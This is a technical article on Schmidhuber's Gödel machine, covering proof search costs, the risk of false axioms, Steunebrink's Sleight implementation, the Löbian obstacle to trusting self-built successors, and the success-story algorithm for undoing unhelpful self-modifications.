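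An optimal rewrite can also turn out badly, because the utility in Schmidhuber's formula is an average over possible futures. He gives the example of a machine that changes its solver to experiment on its environment. The experiments may have been worth trying even if their results later suggest the machine should have kept its old behavior. Suppose an experiment reduces the machine's reward by 100 units but has a 10% chance of revealing something that adds 2,000. The expected gain is 100 units, so the machine should run the experiment, even though it will lose 100 units nine times out of ten.

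### Consistent axioms can be false

The theorem assumes that the formal system is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation. Schmidhuber's proof also needs the statements that the system proves about utility to be true, because he infers that switching is better from the fact that the machine has proved it. Consistency doesn't guarantee this, since a consistent system can prove false statements.

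Suppose the lever breaks after a million presses, but the axioms imply that it will work forever. The axioms can still be consistent, because a lever that works forever involves no contradiction. The machine finds a valid proof of the target theorem, starts the loop and earns a million units. It then spends its remaining 9,998,000,000 steps pressing the broken lever, because it no longer has a proof searcher that could find something better to do.

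False theorems are possible even in pure arithmetic. Gödel showed that a consistent system of the kind he studied can't prove its own consistency. Adding the axiom that such a system is inconsistent therefore creates no contradiction, even though the axiom is false.

Zhang and colleagues make the same assumption as Schmidhuber when they apply his theorem to their own design for a self-improving program. They write that consistency turns the proof into "a true utility comparison". This is correct in the narrow case where the comparison comes down to a finite calculation that the system can carry out itself. A consistent system can't prove a wrong answer there, because the answer would contradict the calculation. But no calculation can show that a lever will keep working, or that a physical computer will always behave as its hardware axioms describe.

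A false axiom can do even more damage if the machine keeps observing the world. Suppose the proof searcher is still running when the lever breaks. It can use state2theorem to record that a press brought no reward, but the axioms imply that every press brings one. The system now contains a contradiction, and in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction. The machine could then prove the target theorem for any $switchprog$, including one that erases the solver without replacing it.

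Schmidhuber points out that probabilities avoid some of these problems. If the axioms give each press a 99.9% chance of a reward, a press without one is unlikely but doesn't contradict them. He suggests treating the hardware the same way, because physical computers make errors. The machine's statements about its own future would then be true only with some probability.

This prevents the contradiction, but the machine can still be wrong. If the axioms fix the chance of a reward at 99.9% and the real chance is 10%, the machine will keep overestimating the lever no matter how often the lever fails. The machine can learn from these failures only if the designer includes environments with less reliable levers among the candidates. Including more environments makes it more likely that one of them matches the real world, but the machine then has to account for all of them in its proofs.

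## The cost of finding proofs, and attempts to build the machine

A Gödel machine can't rewrite itself until it has found a proof, and it has to find the proof early enough in its lifetime to benefit from the rewrite. The initial search, which Schmidhuber calls Bias-Optimal Proof Search (BIOPS), applies universal search to proof techniques and can be extremely slow.

### How BIOPS divides its time

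The designer gives every proof technique $w$ a probability $P(w)$. If the programming language has $K$ instructions, a technique of $l$ instructions could get $K^{-l}$. Phase $i$ has a budget of $2^i$ steps, in which BIOPS runs each technique with $P(w) \geq 2^{-i}$ for at most $2^i P(w)$ steps and then undoes the technique's changes to the scratch area.

If some technique $w$ can prove theorems of difficulty $k$ in at most $f(k)$ steps, BIOPS can prove them in $O(f(k)/P(w))$ steps, which simplifies to $O(f(k))$. The limit $f(k)$ must hold whenever the technique starts. Techniques can read the machine's latest inputs, so the same technique may produce different proofs at different times.

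In practice, the factor $1/P(w)$ determines whether the search is feasible. Suppose the shortest technique that leads to a useful rewrite is 100 bits long, so that $P(w) = 2^{-100}$, and needs a million steps. In a language with 64 equally likely instructions, each instruction takes 6 bits, so 100 bits is only about 17 instructions. The technique can't finish until phase 120, when it gets $2^{20}$ steps, slightly more than a million. The table shows how long that phase takes if it uses all its allotted steps on a computer that carries out $10^{18}$ steps a second, along with the times for shorter techniques that also need a million steps.

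| Length of the technique | Phase in which it finishes | Steps in that phase | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 60 | $1.2 \times 10^{18}$ | 1.2 seconds |
| 60 bits | 80 | $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ | 14 days |
| 80 bits | 100 | $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ | 40,000 years |
| 100 bits | 120 | $1.3 \times 10^{36}$ | 42 billion years |

The last figure is about three times the age of the universe, and the first 119 phases together take just as long again.

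The machine in the lever world, which had a lifetime of $10^{10}$ steps, finished its proof before step 1,000,000. If the search gets half of the machine's time, it has 500,000 steps by then, enough to complete phase 17. A technique that takes 1,000 steps can finish in phase 17 only if its probability is at least 1/128. With 64 equally likely instructions to choose from, the technique would have to be a single instruction. If the machine searched for half of its lifetime instead, it could find a technique of three instructions. For a technique this short to work, the designer would practically have to build the proof into the language.

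Schmidhuber knows that the designer has to help. He ends his paper by asking which generally useful theorems to add to the axioms, so that the searcher doesn't have to prove them from scratch. Each 6-bit instruction that such a theorem saves makes the search 64 times faster.

The proof search also takes time from the solver. If the search uses half of the machine's time and never finds a proof, the solver runs at half speed for as long as the machine runs. The machine may then do worse than the solver would have done alone.

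BIOPS is still far better than trying all possible proofs in order of length. Suppose the shortest useful proof is 10,000 bits long. There are more than $10^{3010}$ strings of that length. But if the proof is regular, for example because it repeats the same argument for each of 1,000 memory cells, a 100-bit technique may produce it, and the search then takes around $10^{36}$ steps. If the proof has no such regularities, the shortest technique may be almost as long as the proof, and BIOPS then has little advantage.

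The search for the first proof has no earlier technique to reuse, but later searches can be faster if the first rewrite leaves the proof searcher in place. The machine can then use OOPS to look for the next target theorem and reuse the technique that produced the first proof. If the next proof needs a 100-bit technique from scratch but only 40 new bits with the old technique's help, the search takes seconds instead of billions of years.

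### Constants that can't shrink

Marcus Hutter's two proof-based methods, HSEARCH and AIXI(t,l), are the most similar to the Gödel machine. HSEARCH starts with a formally specified problem, such as finding the prime factors of an integer, and one instance of it. It searches all proofs in order of length for programs that provably solve every instance and for proven limits on their running times. Meanwhile, it spends most of its time running whichever program has the lowest proven limit for that instance.

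Schmidhuber objects that HSEARCH proves more than necessary. Someone who wants to factorize one integer has to wait for a program that provably factorizes all of them. A Gödel machine only has to prove that a change raises its own utility, so it could adopt a program that works for that integer and fails for others.

Unlike HSEARCH, AIXI(t,l) can maximize reward. After a long set-up phase, it still has to run all the programs it has collected for up to $t$ steps each before every action. It then takes the action output by the program with the highest estimate of its own reward. There can be up to $2^l$ programs, each at most $l$ bits long. With $l = 100$ and $t = 1{,}000$, one action could take $1.3 \times 10^{33}$ steps, or 40 million years at $10^{18}$ steps a second.

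These slowdowns can never shrink, because the part of each method that searches for proofs is fixed. Schmidhuber puts the typical slowdown at far more than a factor of $10^{1000}$. A Gödel machine can replace its proof searcher with a faster one if it proves that this is worthwhile. However, its first proof searcher is a form of universal search, for which he gives the same figure. The Gödel machine therefore starts with the kind of constant slowdown it is meant to remove, and it must find a proof under that slowdown before it can remove anything. Schmidhuber writes that after a useful rewrite the restrictions of O()-optimality "need not be an issue any more". This is true, but it assumes that the machine can find such a rewrite and prove it worthwhile.

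Doubling the speed of the whole proof searcher would let it reach proof techniques that are one bit longer in the same time, so 20 doublings would gain 20 bits. A single rewrite that gave better probabilities to the proof techniques, an option Schmidhuber mentions, could gain 20 bits. This rewrite is harder to justify because the machine has to prove something about which techniques will succeed in the future.

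### Limits in principle

Even with unlimited time, a Gödel machine would miss any improvement whose value doesn't follow from its axioms. Schmidhuber accepts that environments can be constructed in which the machine never proves a target theorem. For example, a machine might get a single reward at the end of its life if its final output is 1 and a certain statement is true, or if its output is 0 and the statement is false. If the axioms can't prove or disprove the statement, the machine can't prove that changing its answer would be an improvement.

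His reply that humans are no better off doesn't meet the objection, since a limit that people share is still a limit.

He has a better answer to an objection based on Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, such as whether it outputs 7 for at least one input. Unless such a property holds for all programs or for none, no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property. Zhang and colleagues apply this to self-improvement, showing that if performance depends only on what a program computes, no procedure can decide for every modified program whether its performance reaches a given threshold. Any evaluator that always gives an answer will therefore accept some bad changes or reject some good ones. A Gödel machine with true axioms rejects some good changes but never accepts bad ones.

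Schmidhuber replies that the theorem is about functions with infinitely many possible inputs, while a Gödel machine deals with a limited number of events in a limited lifetime, and this meets the objection. The machine also doesn't need a procedure that works for every program, since a proof about one particular rewrite is enough. In the lever world, it only had to prove something about a loop that presses a lever, so the undecidability of other programs made no difference.

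Even a question that can be answered in finite time may take too long to answer. A machine could find out what a program will do over the next billion steps by simulating it, but the simulation may take a billion steps or more. By then, the period in which the rewrite was supposed to help would be over. Zhang and colleagues avoid undecidability by having their program simulate itself for a limited number of steps, $T$. The result is reliable for those steps, but a change that looks good for 1,000 steps can still do harm at step 1,001.

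Another objection comes from Manuel Blum's speed-up theorem of 1967. Blum showed that some problems have no fastest program, because for every program that solves them, there is another that is exponentially faster on all but a finite number of inputs. For large enough speed-ups, no general method can find the faster program. Schmidhuber replies that the machine will ignore improvements it can't prove. That concedes the point, although his reply to Rice would also have worked here, because the finite number of exceptions may include every input the machine will ever receive. The target theorem also doesn't require the machine to find the fastest program, and a rewrite that keeps the proof searcher leaves further speed-ups possible.

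The "no free lunch" theorems show that all search methods do equally well on average if every possible problem is equally likely, which seems to rule out a universal problem solver. Schmidhuber replies, correctly, that the theorems apply only to this special case. Real problems have regularities that a machine can exploit. But the machine can't prove that a method will exploit them unless its axioms describe those regularities, so the designer has to supply the relevant assumptions.

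Schmidhuber's weakest reply is to the objection that theorems are hard to prove automatically. In 2006 he pointed out that important proofs, such as that of the four color theorem, relied heavily on computers. In that case, however, people devised the strategy and the computer worked through the cases. He added that conventional theorem provers didn't use O()-optimal search, but even an optimal search is impractical if it takes 42 billion years. He also noted that humans and Gödel machines face the same fundamental limits when a proof is hard to find, though in practice they differ in how quickly they find the proofs that do exist.

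### What Steunebrink built

Bas Steunebrink and Schmidhuber tried to turn the design into software. By 2011 they had built a virtual machine, a program that imitates a computer, to run a Gödel machine. They also considered several ways of organizing the proof search, each of which would lead to a different version of the machine. The central sections of their chapter "Towards an Actual Gödel Machine Implementation", published in the 2012 book *Theoretical Foundations of Artificial General Intelligence*, cover self-reflective systems, which can inspect and change themselves while they run.

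In his 2013 interview with Muehlhauser, Steunebrink described a self-reflective programming system called Sleight, which he had developed as a platform for the Gödel machine. Programmers write in Scheme, a dialect of LISP. A compiler translates their code for Sleight's virtual machine, which lets a running program read and change the virtual machine's internal registers. These include the values of all variables and the list of unfinished function calls. Sleight stores all code in variables, so a program can also read and rewrite its own code.

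Steunebrink wanted programs to be able to inspect and change themselves at any time. He contrasted Sleight with a machine that can change any of its own registers, but only at two o'clock every night. Sleight divides its work into very small blocks and allows an interruption between any two of them. On an ordinary desktop computer, this gives a program about 50 million chances a second to inspect itself.

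When a program inspects its own list of function calls, the inspection adds calls to the list. Sleight therefore interrupts a process before inspecting it, unless the programmer chooses to let it continue. To change its interpreter's state as well, a program needs access to that state. Some earlier designs provided this by running the interpreter on a second interpreter, the second on a third, and so on without end. Sleight uses one interpreter and a stack of saved interpreter states. To go up a level, it takes a state off the stack and continues from there, and to go down, it saves the current state on the stack. Steunebrink calls this a "reflective bungalow", in contrast to the earlier towers of interpreters. He took the idea from earlier languages and added the frequent interruptions.

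All of this worked. Sleight could run a solver, a proof searcher and a scheduler side by side as separate processes. A process could easily disable itself but could not crash the virtual machine. However, a Gödel machine that made a bad rewrite could still ruin its own solver.

The Gödel machine itself was unfinished. Steunebrink was still encoding the rules by which Sleight runs programs, so that a program running on Sleight could use them. This step corresponds to supplying the hardware axioms. The rules were very simple, but he saw possible theoretical hurdles, including Löb's theorem. He also didn't know how well existing theorem provers would work, since they usually assume that what they reason about doesn't change while they run. In a Gödel machine, they would have to reason about a running program that has limited time and memory and contains the prover. Steunebrink didn't report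 that the machine had proved a target theorem or rewritten itself.

He also doubted that anyone could program a Gödel machine, start it and wait for the results. In case that approach failed, he was working on AERA, a system meant to grow from a small initial program. He expected that people would have to spend a lot of time testing and correcting such a system, much as schools do with children.

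The work on Sleight suggests that giving a program access to its own running code is a manageable engineering problem. The project had not progressed far enough to show how much computation it takes to find proofs.

### An equivalence on paper

In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues connected the Gödel machine with current research on self-improving language models. They define a program that recovers its own source code, simulates that code for at most $T$ steps, evaluates the result and outputs a modified version of itself, which then repeats the process. The program can use almost any evaluator and almost any method of making the modifications.

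To turn this program into a Gödel machine, the researchers replace both parts. The new evaluator accepts a change only if the simulation contains a valid proof of a target theorem whose time $t_1$ has not yet passed. The new modifier is BIOPS, which saves its progress between rounds and leaves the code unchanged if it hasn't found a proof. Zhang and colleagues then prove that every program of this kind matches some Gödel machine, and vice versa. The two start with the same code, make the same rewrites in the same order, and behave the same way toward the environment between rewrites.

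This theorem is about programs that have not been implemented. The researchers state that they produced no specialized code or data for the study. The equivalence is unsurprising because they built the two new parts from Schmidhuber's definitions, and it carries over his problems as well as his guarantees. The modifier searches for proofs in the same order as BIOPS, so it has the same constant factor, and a 100-bit technique is just as infeasible to find.

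The theorem also doesn't show that a language model could become a Gödel machine, because the program doesn't have to contain a language model. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the evidence doesn't show that any existing model has complete access to its own workings. For example, a model can't read all of its own weights while it runs. Sleight was designed to give programs this kind of access.

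### What stronger provers change

Automated provers have become much stronger since Steunebrink gave his interview. Language models can now write proofs in formal languages such as Lean, and a small program checks every step. The Gödel machine's optimality theorem holds for any initial proof searcher, so a designer could replace BIOPS with a language model. The machine's instructions for building proofs don't allow invalid steps, so the model's mistakes would waste time but could not trigger a rewrite without a proof.

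A trained model could find proofs far faster than BIOPS because it concentrates on steps that resemble those in successful proofs, while BIOPS is guided only by the axioms and probabilities that the designer supplies. Suppose that one attempt takes a model $10^{12}$ steps and one in a million succeeds. The model would need about $10^{18}$ steps on average, which would take one second on the computer in the table. BIOPS might need billions of years for the same proof. The success rate is an assumption, and it could be much lower for target theorems, which differ in several ways from the theorems that people usually give to provers.

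In mathematics, a person normally supplies the statement to prove, but a Gödel machine has to come up with a rewrite and choose when to make it before it has one. The statement is then about what a running program will do, including how long each part of it will take.

A proof would have to cover the machine's hardware as well as the mathematics. Suppose one of the machine's routines adds up the numbers from 1 to $n$ with $n$ additions, and the machine considers replacing it with the formula $n(n+1)/2$, which takes three operations. For $n = 1{,}000$, this saves 997 steps per call. A prover can easily show that the formula gives the right sum for every whole number. But on a machine with 64-bit numbers, the product $n(n+1)$ becomes too large at $n = 2^{32}$, about 4.3 billion, although the sum itself would still fit. Under the hardware axioms, the machine therefore can't prove the replacement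 correct unless it can show that $n$ stays below this value. Tests with small numbers would not reveal the problem.

Even if the machine can show this, it must also prove that the rewrite will save more steps than it takes. If making the change takes 5,000 steps, the new routine has to run at least six times with $n = 1{,}000$ to save more than that, so the machine has to prove that its solver will call the routine often enough. It also has to rule out harmful side effects. With the faster routine, the solver may send its outputs earlier, and the environment may react differently to them, so the proof may need assumptions about the environment even though the change looks purely mathematical.

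Using a language model as the proof searcher can also make target theorems harder to prove. The machine has to prove that switching now is better than continuing to search, but a better searcher is more likely to soon find a rewrite worth waiting for. It is also very hard to prove anything about which rewrites a neural network with billions of weights would find. In the lever world, the known maximum reward solved this problem. Elsewhere, the machine could limit itself to rewrites that leave the network in place and speed up some other routine. The network would keep searching whether or not the machine switched, so little would be lost by switching early.

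### Writing true axioms

A prover works out what follows from the axioms, but it can't establish that the axioms are true. If an axiom wrongly implies that a lever will work forever, a stronger prover will reach that false conclusion sooner.

The problem is manageable for the hardware. Schmidhuber says that axioms can completely describe any abstract model of a computer, and Sleight's simple rules show how short such a description could be. A power failure or a faulty memory chip may still make the physical computer deviate from the model, but engineers can make such errors rare.

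The environment is much harder to describe. A cautious designer could assume only that some computable probability distribution governs the world's reactions. This assumption is weak enough that it may well be true, but it makes useful proofs nearly impossible. It allows a world that has behaved normally so far but will punish the machine from $t_1$ onward whenever its output differs from what it would have been without the rewrite. If the punishment is larger than anything the rewrite can gain, the rewrite is a mistake in that world. The same argument applies to every rewrite that changes the machine's outputs, so the machine can't justify any of them if the proof has to hold in every world the axioms allow.

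The designer can get around this by giving each possible world a probability, as the Speed Prior does. Suppose a rewrite gains 10 units in an ordinary world with a probability of 99.9% and loses 5,000 units in a hostile one with a probability of 0.1%. The expected gain is 9.99 minus 5, or 4.99 units, so the rewrite is worthwhile. But if the designer should have given the hostile world a probability of 1%, the rewrite has an expected loss of 40.1 units. The machine cannot prove which probability is right, because the probabilities are among its axioms. In a realistic case, it would also have to bound an average over a vast number of worlds instead of two.

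Some tasks, such as finding a short route through a network of points or settling a mathematical conjecture, hardly involve an environment. The axioms only have to describe the task and the computer, and a designer can get these right. The main obstacle is then finding the proof, so stronger provers could help substantially. For a robot that has to find gasoline, it is also hard to write correct axioms about the environment, and better provers don't solve that problem.

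A language model might help by turning observations and technical manuals into formal axioms. Somebody would then have to check these axioms against the world, which would provide evidence for them but not proof.

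## Whether the machine can trust a successor that also relies on proofs

Even with true axioms and a fast prover, a Gödel machine may be unable to justify replacing its proof searcher with a better one. The new searcher will make further rewrites, and the machine has to prove in advance that these will turn out well. The obvious argument is that the new searcher acts only on proofs and that whatever it proves is true. But if both searchers use the same axioms, the machine can't prove the second claim, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

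Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this problem the "Löbian obstacle" in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, a 2013 draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). An agent "tiles" if it would build successors on its own pattern, so that the pattern can repeat like tiles on a floor. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) works through the problem in a simple model and applies it to the Gödel machine.

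The MIRI papers describe an agent that builds a successor, while a Gödel machine changes its own code as it runs. The problem of trusting a successor still applies to the Gödel machine. In his interview with Muehlhauser, Steunebrink called the successor approach a generalization of changing a program in place.

### Where the proof stops

Suppose the machine controls a pump. Every morning it reads a sensor and picks a setting for the day. The standard setting always earns 10 units. The machine may pick another setting only if it has found a proof that this setting will earn at least 10 units that day. It now considers replacing its proof searcher with one that is twice as fast but uses the same axioms and proof checker.

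In Fallenstein and Soares's model, the machine only has to prove that the rewrite will do at least as well as a default policy, which here means using the standard setting every day. The proof would go like this:

1. Each day, the new searcher's machine will use either the standard setting or a setting that it has proved will earn at least 10 units.
2. The standard setting earns 10 units.
3. If the new searcher proves that a setting will earn at least 10 units, the setting will earn at least 10 units.
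4. The machine will therefore earn at least 10 units every day, as much as with the standard setting.

The machine can establish the first statement by reading the new searcher's code, and its axioms include the second. It can't derive the third, even though a programmer who believes the axioms would accept it immediately. Designers use the same reasoning to justify building such a machine.

If the new searcher had already found a particular proof, the machine could check it and rely on its conclusion. But the third statement has to cover every proof the new searcher might find later, including proofs about sensor readings that haven't occurred yet.

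### Löb's theorem

Let $T$ be the machine's formal system, and let $\Box_T P$ be the statement "$T$ proves $P$". The symbol $\vdash$ means "proves". For any statement $P$, Löb's theorem says:

$$\text{if } T \vdash (\Box_T P \rightarrow P), \text{ then } T \vdash P$$

$T$ can prove "if $T$ can prove $P$, then $P$ is true" only when it can already prove $P$. To prove that a future proof about a pump setting can be trusted, $T$ must already be able to prove that the setting will earn at least 10 units.

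The theorem follows from Gödel's result that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. Suppose $T$ proves "if $T$ proves $P$, then $P$". Let $U$ be $T$ with the added axiom "$P$ is false". Then $U$ can prove that $T$ does not prove $P$. If $U$ were inconsistent, $T$ could prove $P$ by assuming that $P$ is false and deriving a contradiction. $U$ can prove this too, so it can prove its own consistency. By Gödel's result, $U$ is therefore inconsistent, which means that $T$ proves $P$.

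A designer could try to solve the problem by adding the third statement as an axiom. Logicians know how to write a system that includes an axiom about its own proofs, but this axiom would make $T$ inconsistent. For example, one setting switches the pump off and earns nothing. The new axiom implies that if $T$ proves this setting will earn at least 10 units, then the setting will earn at least 10 units. By Löb's theorem, $T$ then proves that the setting will earn at least 10 units. $T$ can also prove that the setting earns nothing, so it contradicts itself and can prove anything.

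### The button that nobody presses

Fallenstein and Soares use an informal example, the "procrastination paradox", to argue that the problem isn't limited to formal proofs. In the example, an agent's only goal is that a button gets pressed eventually, no matter when. If the agent doesn't press it now, it will be in the same situation one step later. It will then either press the button or have found an argument that the button will get pressed even if it waits again. If the agent trusts its future arguments, it concludes that the button will get pressed in either case, so it can wait. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the agent never presses the button.

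If the agent uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, without an axiom that it can trust its own proofs, this reasoning fails and the agent presses the button. The Löbian obstacle therefore prevents the paradox here, and any way around the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

The paradox arises only if pressing the button later is worth as much as pressing it now. If each step of waiting reduced the value by 1%, the agent could prove only that waiting guarantees 99% of what it could get by pressing now. A Gödel machine's utility function can discount delay in this way. But an axiom of complete self-trust would make the system inconsistent whatever the utility function.

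### Do the levels collapse into one?

Schmidhuber argues that all levels of self-improvement collapse into one. His argument correctly describes what a target theorem means, since the utilities it compares already include the effects of later rewrites, but it doesn't show that the machine can prove such a theorem. To prove that a new proof searcher raises utility, the machine has to establish something about the rewrites that the searcher will later make. Putting all of them into one theorem makes that theorem harder to prove, and the obvious proof uses the statement that Löb's theorem prevents the machine from proving.

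Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent. He can assume this because he is reasoning about the machine from outside. The machine's proofs can use only what follows from its axioms, and if those axioms are consistent, they can't prove their own consistency. If the axioms are true, the designer could safely add another stating that they are consistent, but the enlarged system couldn't prove its own consistency either.

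The problem affects even Schmidhuber's example of an easy proof, a rewrite that makes part of the proof searcher twice as fast. Suppose the speed-up lets the machine find its next rewrite at step 5,000,000 instead of step 10,000,000. Finding it early gains the machine 5,000,000 units if that next rewrite earns an extra unit per step, but loses it 5,000,000 if the rewrite loses a unit per step. To prove that the speed-up is worthwhile, the machine has to rule out such a loss, so it needs some reason to trust its own later proofs.

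Fallenstein and Soares find another difficulty, which concerns the option of not switching. A Gödel machine that doesn't switch goes on searching with its current axioms, which it can't prove consistent. If they are inconsistent, it could accept any rewrite, including, by luck, the best one possible. It therefore can't rule out that continuing to search would bring more utility than switching. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that their method of justifying rewrites doesn't work for Gödel machines.

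Some target theorems can still be proved. In the lever world, the machine could justify switching to a loop that only presses the lever, because no program can earn more per step and any later rewrite would start at least one step late. This holds even for a rewrite that an inconsistent machine adopts by luck, so the machine doesn't have to trust its proof searcher. The loop also contains no proof searcher, so its effect is easy to calculate.

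### Other rewrites that escape

A machine may also be able to replace its solver while keeping its proof searcher. Suppose the current solver earns 3 units per step and a new one earns 5. Whichever solver is running, the searcher will next replace it after a million steps, and will install the same program in both cases. The new solver earns 2,000,000 more units before that replacement, and the two futures are identical afterward. This is true even if the later rewrite is terrible, because it does the same damage in both futures.

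The machine still has to prove that the searcher will behave the same way in both cases. This may be difficult because proof techniques can read the solver's code and the inputs that result from its actions. Keeping the same proof checker isn't enough, because the new searcher in the pump example also used the old checker.

A machine with a limited lifetime can avoid this problem in a more general way. Löb's theorem is about proofs of any length, but such a machine will only ever produce proofs up to some maximum length, say a million bits. For any statement $P$, the machine could check every string up to that length. If it finds a proof of $P$, it has proved $P$. If it finds none, the successor won't find one within the limit either. In both cases, the machine has established that if the successor proves $P$, then $P$ is true.

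As with Rice's theorem, the limited lifetime removes the obstacle in principle, but the proof can still take a lot of computation. The machine can't check every string of a million bits, because there are $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ of them. Logicians know much shorter ways to prove statements of this kind, but the proofs still get longer as the limit rises, and the machine has to complete them before it can benefit from the rewrite.

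Checking everything in advance would also defeat the purpose of building a better searcher. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff proposed that an agent should be able to justify a successor without predicting exactly what it will do, a requirement they called the Vingean principle after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares consider the case where the successor is far more intelligent than the agent reasoning about it.

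### Axioms that can vouch for other axioms

The simplest repair is to give the successor weaker axioms. Let $T_0$ be ZFC. Let $T_1$ be ZFC plus axioms stating that whatever $T_0$ proves is true, let $T_2$ add the same kind of axioms about $T_1$, and so on. A machine that uses $T_7$ can adopt a searcher that uses $T_6$, because its axioms include "whatever $T_6$ proves is true". It can then adopt one that uses $T_5$ in the same way. After seven such rewrites the machine reaches $T_0$, and it can't justify another one by the same argument.

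Fallenstein and Soares consider this unsatisfactory, but the limit needn't matter much in practice. A machine with a lifetime of $10^{10}$ steps could start with $T_n$ for $n = 10^{10}$ and never run out, because each rewrite takes at least one step. The axioms follow a simple rule, so the designer wouldn't have to list them individually. A pump controller might also never need the theorems it loses as it rewrites itself, many of which concern the reliability of formal systems. But a machine with no fixed lifetime would eventually run out, whatever number it started with.

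Fallenstein found a more promising construction in 2013, an infinite sequence of systems that prove only true statements, where each system can justify trusting the next. The numbers now go up, so a machine could make any number of rewrites. However, this trust covers only the next system's proofs of statements that a finite calculation would refute if they were false. "The tank will never overflow" is such a statement if a program can calculate the tank's level on any given day. If the tank ever overflows, the program will find the overflow by checking the days in order.

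A comparison of utilities over an infinite future doesn't look like a statement of this kind. Fallenstein and Soares convert it into one by giving later rewards less weight, so that the weights add up to a finite total. Suppose the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, and the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. After three steps, a rewrite has earned a weighted total of 0.3. All later steps can add at most 1/8, so its final total can't exceed 0.425. If the default policy earns 0.5 within some number of steps, a finite calculation refutes the claim that the rewrite is at least as good. To prove the claim, the machine has to show that no such refutation exists at any number of steps. The method only works if a program can calculate the expected rewards and the weights, so it doesn't cover every utility function a designer might want.

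Both constructions address whether a machine can trust its successor. Neither removes the difficulty of trusting a machine that doesn't switch, because it keeps its current axioms and can't use them to prove that they are sound.

### Trust based on probabilities

In 2013, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz tried to avoid the Löbian obstacle with a system that assigns probabilities to statements, including statements about its own probabilities. Fallenstein then showed that the procrastination paradox returns in this system in almost the same form, so avoiding Löb's theorem does not guarantee sensible decisions.

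Schmidhuber suggests putting probabilities into the axioms, which helps a machine cope with unexpected events in its environment. This doesn't by itself help the machine trust a successor, because it still uses proofs to work out the probabilities. It would have to prove that the probabilities its successor derives are correct, which is the same problem again.

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) have the agent decide by expected utility instead of proofs. They say that one agent trusts another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other when given the chance, and that an agent tiles if its earlier versions trust its later ones.

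Some ways of making decisions fail this test. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for \$10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent \$100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth \$45 on average. After heads, paying only loses the agent \$10, so an agent that considers only its present situation refuses. Before the toss, such an agent would therefore choose to rewrite its decision rule.

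Demski and colleagues study updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to in advance. One version, UDT 1.1, chooses its responses to all possible observations in a single calculation. It is easy to prove that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if its utility depends only on its behavior, not on how it reaches its decisions. But the proof involves nothing like trust, because the agent has settled all of its later actions beforehand.

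The other version, UDT 1.0, chooses each response separately and may not know what it will do later, so it can fail to coordinate its choices. In one example, an agent chooses between a red and a green button, forgets its choice, then chooses again. It gets \$10 for choosing green twice, \$5 for choosing red twice and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that its other choice is red, it picks red, which is worth \$4 on average, over green, which is worth \$2. It would do better to rewrite itself to pick green both times.

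Demski and colleagues prove that UDT 1.0 doesn't strictly prefer to modify itself if several assumptions hold. One rules out coordination problems of this kind, and another limits each self-modification to changing the response to a single observation. The most demanding, "Faith in Joint Argmax", requires the agent to estimate the value of its future best choice at least as highly as if it already knew the choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move.

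An undated technical note, *Tiling Without Omniscience*, relaxes this assumption by allowing the estimate to be too low by some amount $\varepsilon$. The error carries over to the result without growing. If the agent may underestimate the value of its future choice by 3 units, it may prefer a self-modification by up to 3 units. This doesn't guarantee tiling unless the error shrinks to zero as the agent learns, for all the self-modifications it is considering.

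These results also assume that an agent already picks the best action according to its own estimates, and they give conditions under which it has no reason to change itself. A Gödel machine, however, may start with a very poor solver and proof searcher, and it needs a reason to replace them. A theory that explains when it has such a reason must cover agents that haven't had time to work out everything that follows from what they know.

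Demski and colleagues suggest starting from logical induction, a 2016 method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Its early probabilities can be almost arbitrary, which is a serious problem for an agent that bases its decisions on what it would have wanted at the start. An earlier attempt to combine the method with UDT produced no tiling theorem. Demski and colleagues have since proposed further conditions that might lead to one, but it is still a conjecture that these are enough.

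## Tests and statistics in place of proofs

Starting in 1994, Schmidhuber built self-modifying learners that undid changes that had not led to faster reward, using what he calls the success-story algorithm. Newer systems use benchmark scores or statistical tests to judge their changes. All of these methods run on existing computers, but none guarantees as much as a proof would.

### Undoing changes that did not pay off

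In the success-story algorithm, the learner's policy chooses its actions, and some of those actions modify the policy itself. As Schmidhuber explains in *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, the learner stores the old values on a stack so that it can restore them later. Let $R(t)$ be the total reward up to time $t$, and let $v_1 < v_2 < \dots < v_k$ be the times of the changes still in force. The learner checks whether

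$$\frac{R(t)}{t} < \frac{R(t)-R(v_1)}{t-v_1} < \dots < \frac{R(t)-R(v_k)}{t-v_k}$$

The first fraction is the average reward per step over the learner's whole life, and each of the others is the average since one of the changes. If the averages don't rise from left to right, the learner undoes its most recent change and checks again, repeating this until the averages rise or no changes are left.

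Suppose the learner earns 100 units in its first 1,000 steps and changes its policy. It earns 200 in the next 1,000 steps, makes a second change, and earns 150 in the 1,000 after that. At step 3,000, the average is 0.15 units per step over its whole life, 0.175 since the first change and 0.15 since the second. The learner keeps the first change but undoes the second, because the average since the second is lower than the average since the first.

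A change can also survive because it leads to a later change that helps. Suppose the first change brings no gain by itself, so the learner earns another 100 units, but it leads to a second change that brings 400 units in 1,000 steps. The averages are then 0.2, 0.25 and 0.4, and both changes survive. If the learner had checked at step 2,000, it would have found no gain and undone the first change. Because the timing of the checks matters, Schmidhuber lets the learner influence it.

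The algorithm compares different periods of a single lifetime, so it can credit a change with an improvement that had another cause. If a lever starts to give more reward at step 1,000, any harmless change made at that moment will seem to have worked. A bad change also stays in effect until the next check, and restoring the old policy can't undo damage already done, such as a robot driving off a cliff.

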